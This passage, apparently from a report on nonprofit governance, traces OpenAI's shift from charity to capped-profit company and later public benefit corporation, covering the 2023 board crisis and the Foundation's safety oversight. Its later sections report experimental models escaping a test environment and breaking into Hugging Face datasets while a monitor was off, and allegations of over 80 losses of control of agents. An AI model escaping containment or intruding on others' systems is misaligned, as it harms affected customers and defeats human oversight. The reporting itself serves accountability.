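Low costs allow an organisation to refuse money from buyers and investors, but its owners may still accept it. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when its founders, who had promised not to carry advertising, agreed to sell it to Facebook for $19 billion. The .org registry earned a large surplus, but its nonprofit owner still tried to sell it. Bluesky took $100 million from investors in 2025 and had only 29 employees at the end of that year.

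Wikimedia's costs are also low partly because of its mission. Volunteers write the articles, and many would probably stop if a company owned the site and sold advertising on it. Some left the Spanish Wikipedia in 2002 because they feared this would happen.

Cost per user also doesn't show how much an organisation must spend before it has any users. If Firefox lost half its users, Mozilla would still have to maintain a whole browser engine, and its cost per user would nearly double. Wikipedia could start on a few servers, and Signal could grow on one man's loan. OpenAI spent about 190 times the amount of that loan in 2025.

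## OpenAI from charity to capped-profit company, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI, the most expensive of these organisations to run, also started as a charity that depended on donations. It announced pledges of $1 billion in December 2015 but collected less than a seventh of that in cash. In 2019 its leaders moved the work into a company that could take investors' money, and left a nonprofit board in charge. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and within five days agreed to reinstate him.

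### The founders' fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop the development of artificial intelligence, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology on behalf of the world. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and messages that OpenAI published.

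The two men discussed concentrated power again while drafting OpenAI's announcement that December. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of AI was "not overly concentrated", and Altman's version said it should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The final text dropped both phrases and called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this wording the next day, and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) also reproduced it. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) ends at "as possible", without "safely".

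These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than their later statements, because neither man was trying to win a lawsuit in 2015. Musk's later accounts agree with the emails. He called OpenAI a "counterweight to Google" in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent.

The founders' idea of sharing power was limited, however. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that as AI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

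In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it would make its research freely available and had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A nonprofit lawyer told the news agency that a charity may change such plans if it reports the change.

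OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to technology that would benefit the public. Its board was self-perpetuating, so no member or donor could vote a director out.

### Why donations fell short

Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk thought this would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

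OpenAI eventually received $137 million in cash. It also received computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google, and $1.8 million from Amazon, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk once said he had given about $100 million. Under questioning in 2026, he put the figure at $38 million, according to *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). That is 28% of the cash, and more than any other known donor gave.

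The yearly figures come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax filings.

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019, when most of the work moved to the company | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing. That was 22 times OpenAI's total spending that year.

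OpenAI's founders at first thought that good ideas mattered more than large computers. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that this had changed, because researchers could now link hundreds of chips to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle. As a result, he said, the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger. A month later he estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would take up to $10 billion in hardware.

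In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, though Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Such sums could have supported a substantial institute for AI safety research, but they were not enough to compete with Google. OpenAI's leaders insisted on competing because they thought only a leading laboratory could influence how AGI turned out.

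Karpathy gave another reason not to stay small. A laboratory that published everything but could not compete might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. If he was right, a small and open OpenAI would have strengthened the company it was meant to check, though universities and smaller firms could have used the published work too.

### The dispute over control

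By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should control it. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He also wanted the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16.

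On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and Musk himself feared one under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that they also questioned Altman's wish to be chief executive and whether he had "political goals".

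Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would give no more money unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. He had already withheld funds during the talks, according to OpenAI, and the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries and running costs.

Musk had great bargaining power at that point. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk said he had supplied 70% of the cash so far, which is consistent with the tax filings and his later testimony. Pfeffer and Salancik expect large funders to exert this kind of pressure, and OpenAI could resist it because Hoffman was willing to replace the money.

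At the trial Musk gave a different account of the quarrel, testifying that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined and that his colleagues had broken an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible. The documents support part of this. In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced their decisions. Two days later they sent word to Musk that they would like to continue as a nonprofit, but by 6 November Brockman was writing that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose.

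Brockman also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the nonprofit, and that he and Sutskever never accepted it. The surrounding notes make that explanation plausible, but they also make it hard to believe that the founders moved to a for-profit structure only reluctantly.

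Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, then dropped the idea. Musk left the board in February.

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. In it, OpenAI promised not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project was close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

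Few companies have promised anything like this, because it would mean giving up the market when it was worth most. But OpenAI itself would judge the rival's values and chance of success, and the board could rewrite the Charter. The principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to a comparison on index.vn.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money or work and share the returns. OpenAI (2019) described the arrangement:

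1. The nonprofit controlled the partnership as its general partner, so the nonprofit's board could overrule the company's managers.
2. Investors and employees were limited partners. They signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.
3. Each investor's return stopped at a fixed multiple of the investment. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.
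4. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Investors had no right to choose the board. The directors could sell the company or its technology, but California and Delaware officials could challenge a sale that harmed the charity.

The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Suppose one of them invested $10 million at a hypothetical company valuation of $1 billion. The investor would own 1% and could receive no more than $1 billion. If later investors did not dilute that 1%, and the company eventually paid out its full value, the money would be split as follows.

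| Value of the company | Value of the 1% stake | Investor's part | Nonprofit's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The company would have to grow 100-fold before the nonprofit received anything from this stake. If new shares halved the stake to 0.5%, the company would have to reach $200 billion first. The actual first round raised over $100 million, so its investors together could take at least $10 billion.

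Many people thought a 100-fold limit on investors' returns was effectively no limit. OpenAI replied in effect that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company owed investors. The cap would make no difference to an ordinary successful start-up, but it would matter enormously if one company earned a large part of the world's income. Even then, it would spread only the money, and control over the technology would depend on the nonprofit's board.

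### Changes to the cap

In March 2018, Altman had considered capping investors' returns at 50 times their investment, a year before he settled on 100 times. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors and negotiated each one separately. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases, a 100-fold cap would stand at 207 times the investment, and after ten at 619. An investor who had not reached the cap by then, and whose stake grew by less than 20% a year from 2025, would never reach it. The nonprofit would keep its claim on returns above the cap, but that claim would be worth much less.

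### Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing before investing in it. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft withdrew the condition.

OpenAI was less able to refuse commercial terms once it needed billions of dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work, and would not do so if licensing conflicted with its mission. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2023 it had committed about $13 billion in total, far more than any other investor.

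According to press reports, Microsoft would get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, then 49% until it had received $92 billion. That ceiling is about seven times Microsoft's $13 billion investment, which fits Altman's remark about a single-digit multiple. Microsoft had no seat on the board.

The contract also limited Microsoft's licences and commercial rights to technology that preceded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. In principle, this stopped one of the world's largest companies from acquiring the technology that OpenAI's founders had feared Google would control.

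Its practical value depended on how AGI was defined. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft may have defined AGI in their contract as a product generating $100 billion in profits. Under the reported profit shares, Microsoft would have received more than $50 billion by then. A system could also be powerful enough to threaten the public long before it earned $100 billion.

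Taking investment changed what OpenAI did. In March 2019 it was focused on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. By 2020, to raise more capital, it needed to show that it could earn revenue sooner, so it built its first product. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left in 2023 and the board did not replace them. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

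On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

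By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or any problem with finance or safety.

Altman came to the office for talks on Sunday, but they failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, in place of Murati. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, but the companies did not merge.

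On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The nonprofit's tax filing lists Shear's pay for his brief tenure as $3,720.

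### Why legal control was not enough

Nobody had the legal right to overrule the four directors. But OpenAI would be worth little without its researchers and computers, and the board could not compel the researchers to stay.

Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year.

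Staff could threaten to resign with less risk than usual because Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who left and promised to match their pay. Microsoft also hosted OpenAI's models and had licences to the company's existing technology. If the staff had moved, the board would have kept the Charter and the company's name, but much of OpenAI's capacity would have passed to a far larger company. The board could therefore have concentrated power more by holding out than by giving in.

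The nonprofit had no comparable resources. Its revenue in 2022 was $44,485, and its tax filings show no pay for D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner in 2022 or 2023. These part-time directors faced a chief executive who had the support of his managers, investors and nearly all his staff.

The board made its position worse by refusing to explain itself. It made a serious accusation against Altman without giving employees an example, and Lightcap then told them that Altman had done nothing improper in the company's finances or safety work. Employees had reasons to sign the letter that included money, loyalty and the fear that OpenAI would collapse, and the number of signatures cannot show which mattered most.

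### The directors' account and their opponents'

Toner gave some of the missing reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had launched ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand and had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving directors inaccurate information about safety procedures and trying to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

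Sutskever later supported the general charge, testifying in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material in the memo came from Murati. He also thought the board had rushed the dismissal because its members were inexperienced.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the board said the firm had found that trust had broken down, but that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. Taylor and Summers replied to Toner's complaint about ChatGPT that ChatGPT used a model already available for more than eight months.

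WilmerHale's investigators had wide access to documents and witnesses, but OpenAI published only a summary, and the board that hired them owed its position to the agreement that brought Altman back. The summary acknowledged that the old board had acted within its authority. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct, so the finding that Altman's removal was not required does not show that it was wrong to remove him. The old directors' more obvious failure was having no plan for keeping the staff.

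Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat after the crisis but still could not appoint a director, so it did not formally control OpenAI. But OpenAI was by then far from the organisation described in its 2016 tax application. It sold products, depended on a for-profit partner and had released GPT-4 without describing the model's size or design. It had also become the serious competitor to Google that Altman wanted in 2015, mostly with Microsoft's money.

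## OpenAI's restructuring and its first year, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the board that had taken over after Altman's return announced a plan to give up the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Ten months later, under pressure from two state attorneys general, OpenAI settled on a different structure. The nonprofit still chooses the company's directors and can stop it from releasing a model, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

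### The plan and its reversal

OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more money. It argued that investors who could provide the sums it needed expected ordinary shares and a simpler structure. According to press reports, the Japanese investor SoftBank could halve a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. This sequence fits the capital explanation of drift, which predicts that the rules on profit and control change first.

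The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so both states supervised its assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran his own investigation.

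In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then OpenAI had already announced, on 5 May, that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the profit caps would go. Jennings credited this change of course to prompting from her office and Bonta's. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote that the talks had led to several changes and that OpenAI was better for them.

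OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
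|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Could overrule managers on anything | A minority shareholder's vote | Chooses directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance them at most | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance them elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the shares and all returns above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion, and a warrant |
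| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No right beyond the powers above |
| Attorneys general | Could supervise the business through the nonprofit | Could supervise only a separate charity | Can supervise the Foundation's use of its powers and enforce the agreements |

### How the Foundation controls the company

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's powers. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company has the same mission as the Foundation and needs the Foundation's written approval to change that mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote for directors.

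The strictest rule concerns safety. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee gives the rule practical force:

1. The committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and sees the information its directors receive.
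2. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
3. If the company's directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them.
4. If the Foundation's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, an attorney general could take them to court.

OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, or explained which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain also criticised the mission-only rule for not expressly covering other subjects, such as lobbying, where the mission and profit may conflict.

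The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. It would have to tell California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, but it would not need the state's permission. An attorney general who objected would have those 21 days to negotiate or go to court, only one day more than the notice California law already requires when a charity sells most of its assets.

### The shares, the warrant and the lost cap

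Microsoft received 27% of the company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation held 26%, which left 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake of $130 billion implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company and $135 billion for Microsoft's stake. Microsoft cannot appoint directors. OpenAI has not published how much of its revenue comes from its largest customer.

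The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years means average growth of 16.6% a year, and would make the company worth about $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The campaigners worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution. The Foundation's 26% stake has a similar effect, because its safety committee may reduce the value of the Foundation's endowment by halting an important release.

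In return, the nonprofit lost its claim on everything above the investors' caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the total of those caps, so the table uses a hypothetical total of $1 trillion. It leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, the warrant and any later dilution.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
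| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes very successful, but far worse off in the extreme case the cap was meant for. However, the reported 20% annual increases in the caps would have reduced the value of the old claim. After ten increases, the break-even point in this example would be about $8.4 trillion instead of $1.35 trillion.

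OpenAI can also reply that a claim on distant profits provides no money today. The nonprofit had almost no income in 2022, and Taylor wrote that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is a real gain for a charity, but money cannot replace the other right the nonprofit gave up. According to the campaigners, Microsoft's licences no longer exclude AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer keep it off the market.

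### The Foundation's assets and grants

Published values for the Foundation's holding range from $130 billion to more than $220 billion. They are consistent once each has its date.

| Date | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $130 billion | 26% of a company worth $500 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $167 billion | $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares |
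| March 2026 | About $190 billion | Shares only, after a new funding round |

The December figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The share rights are presumably the warrant. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. The higher figure of $221.5 billion assumes the stake stayed at 26%.

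At these values the Foundation is the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants are still small. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, although it did not receive its new shares until late October. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The grants include $50 million, announced in the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts or local journalism.

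One billion dollars is about 0.5% of $190 billion. The campaigners point out that a private foundation would have to spend 5% a year, or $9.5 billion. They find the slow pace odd because Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. In the Foundation's defence, it made its first full-time hires only in March, and spending billions well takes time. But it has also promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks without giving a timetable, and at $1 billion a year that would take 25 years.

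### The 2026 principles and the 2018 Charter

In April 2026 Altman published five principles, and by June OpenAI (2026) was describing them as the guide to its work. They oppose concentrated power more strongly than the 2018 Charter did, and drop its qualifier "unduly". Altman warned that a handful of companies might control superintelligence, and called for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by laboratories alone.

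OpenAI commits to less in the principles than it did in the Charter. It had pledged to assist a rival close to AGI, but now expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects before going further. The principles specify no event that would oblige OpenAI to stop.

One argument for dropping the old pledge is that if several laboratories were equally close to AGI, OpenAI would have to choose one to help, and the combined project might hold more power than either did before. Altman did not make that argument. He promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not mention that the pledge had been dropped.

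The Charter keeps some legal standing because OpenAI promised California that the company would publish it as a description of the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, including the pledge to assist a rival. But the pledge does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement. California could go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down. If OpenAI kept competing when the Charter required it to stop, the state would have to prove that the company had abandoned its mission, which would be harder. The rival would have no claim under the agreement with California because it is not a party to it.

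### Why Musk's suit failed

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. The suit failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late.

The time limit for such a claim generally starts when the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the conduct at issue. Musk had argued with his co-founders about a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, five years before he sued.

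OpenAI won the verdict, but no court has decided whether it kept its promises to Musk or whether its leaders used charitable assets properly. The attorneys general were not parties, so the result does not limit what they can do. The case shows that a donor's lawsuit offers little protection against gradual change, because each step may look too small to fight over, and the early steps may be too old to challenge by the time the whole change is obvious.

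### The first year of oversight

The trial produced the best public evidence that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony weakens one common criticism. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The old board tried to in November 2023, and Kolter's committee has since slowed some releases. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

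The two boards also have nearly the same members. At first Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. The agreements required the Foundation to have a second director who sat only on its board within a year. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, and had led similar research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

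Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also run the company. If those nine approved a risky release, the Foundation could remove them only if some of them voted to remove themselves or their colleagues, because the other two directors, Kolter and Christiano, have only two votes between them. The attorneys general accepted this overlap and required only that directors with both roles attend annual training on their separate duties.

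The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. He is an odd choice for that purpose, since he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 15% over the next three years. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

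The committee may not have enough staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive as of September. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization", although the agreements give the Foundation both tasks. OpenAI must provide the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree, so the board could correct any shortage.

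Of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also reports that he, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

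These interests do not prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI. Directors can withdraw from decisions that affect them, and Altman is the only director who works for the company. But the agreements let the company's board decide which of its members count as independent, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the board has the required majority of independent directors.

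### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, the day it announced Vélez and Vince, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

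Decisions about how to test such models are safety decisions, so the company's directors may consider only the mission when making them. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable. In June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that OpenAI did not have to stop them. In July, they resumed testing three days after a related failure. One of OpenAI's monitoring systems was not running on the tests. The campaigners rate OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule.

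The word "potentially" is justified because engineers can misjudge a warning without thinking about profit, and no public evidence shows what the directors knew or considered. It is also unclear whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the earlier warnings. The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but its authority also covers the development of unreleased models like these. However, its part-time directors can supervise internal tests only if someone reports problems to them.

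In response, OpenAI published a technical report in August, said the committee would oversee its investigation, and paused much of the work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security requirements. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four outside organisations to examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain acknowledges those cases and credits OpenAI for the pause. But it criticises OpenAI for not having updated its main safety framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it every year, and for starting to update it only after the damage.

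### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

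No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. His point about the industry is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI is unusually dangerous, but a weaker one to the claim that it misled people about its precautions.

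Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under charity law or the 2025 agreement. He would probably need evidence of the directors' motives to show that they had broken the mission-only rule, whereas he can support a claim that OpenAI misled the public by comparing its statements with its conduct. Although the agreement had promised his office regular meetings and timely information, he still needed subpoenas.

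The state is seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. These matter more than the penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former employees. Christiano published the same words when he joined the Foundation's board.

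### Mission drift and the planned listing

OpenAI has drifted from the purpose it stated in 2015. It began as a charity with no plans for commercial products and became one of the most valuable companies in the world, with a narrower role for the nonprofit and no cap on profits. This shift has persisted through the 2023 crisis and two restructurings. Altman would dispute that it amounts to abandoning the mission, because he thinks OpenAI spreads power by making capable AI available to as many people as possible. Hundreds of millions of people do use ChatGPT, many without paying, but OpenAI keeps control over what the models can do, what they cost and who may use them.

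No investor can appoint a director of OpenAI, so investors have not captured the company, but they can help to remove directors. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes may dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months, or three of the current nine directors. Investors could therefore help to dismiss a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

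A stock market listing would put more pressure on this arrangement. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would improve oversight in some ways, because public companies must disclose their finances and their dealings with directors. The Foundation could also sell shares and pay for grants more easily.

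If the Foundation sold shares, other investors could more easily remove a director it wants to keep. Assuming each share has one vote, they need about 86% of the remaining shares to do so while the Foundation votes its 22.3% against removal. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%.

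## DeepMind's failed independence plan and Anthropic's trust, 2014 to 2026

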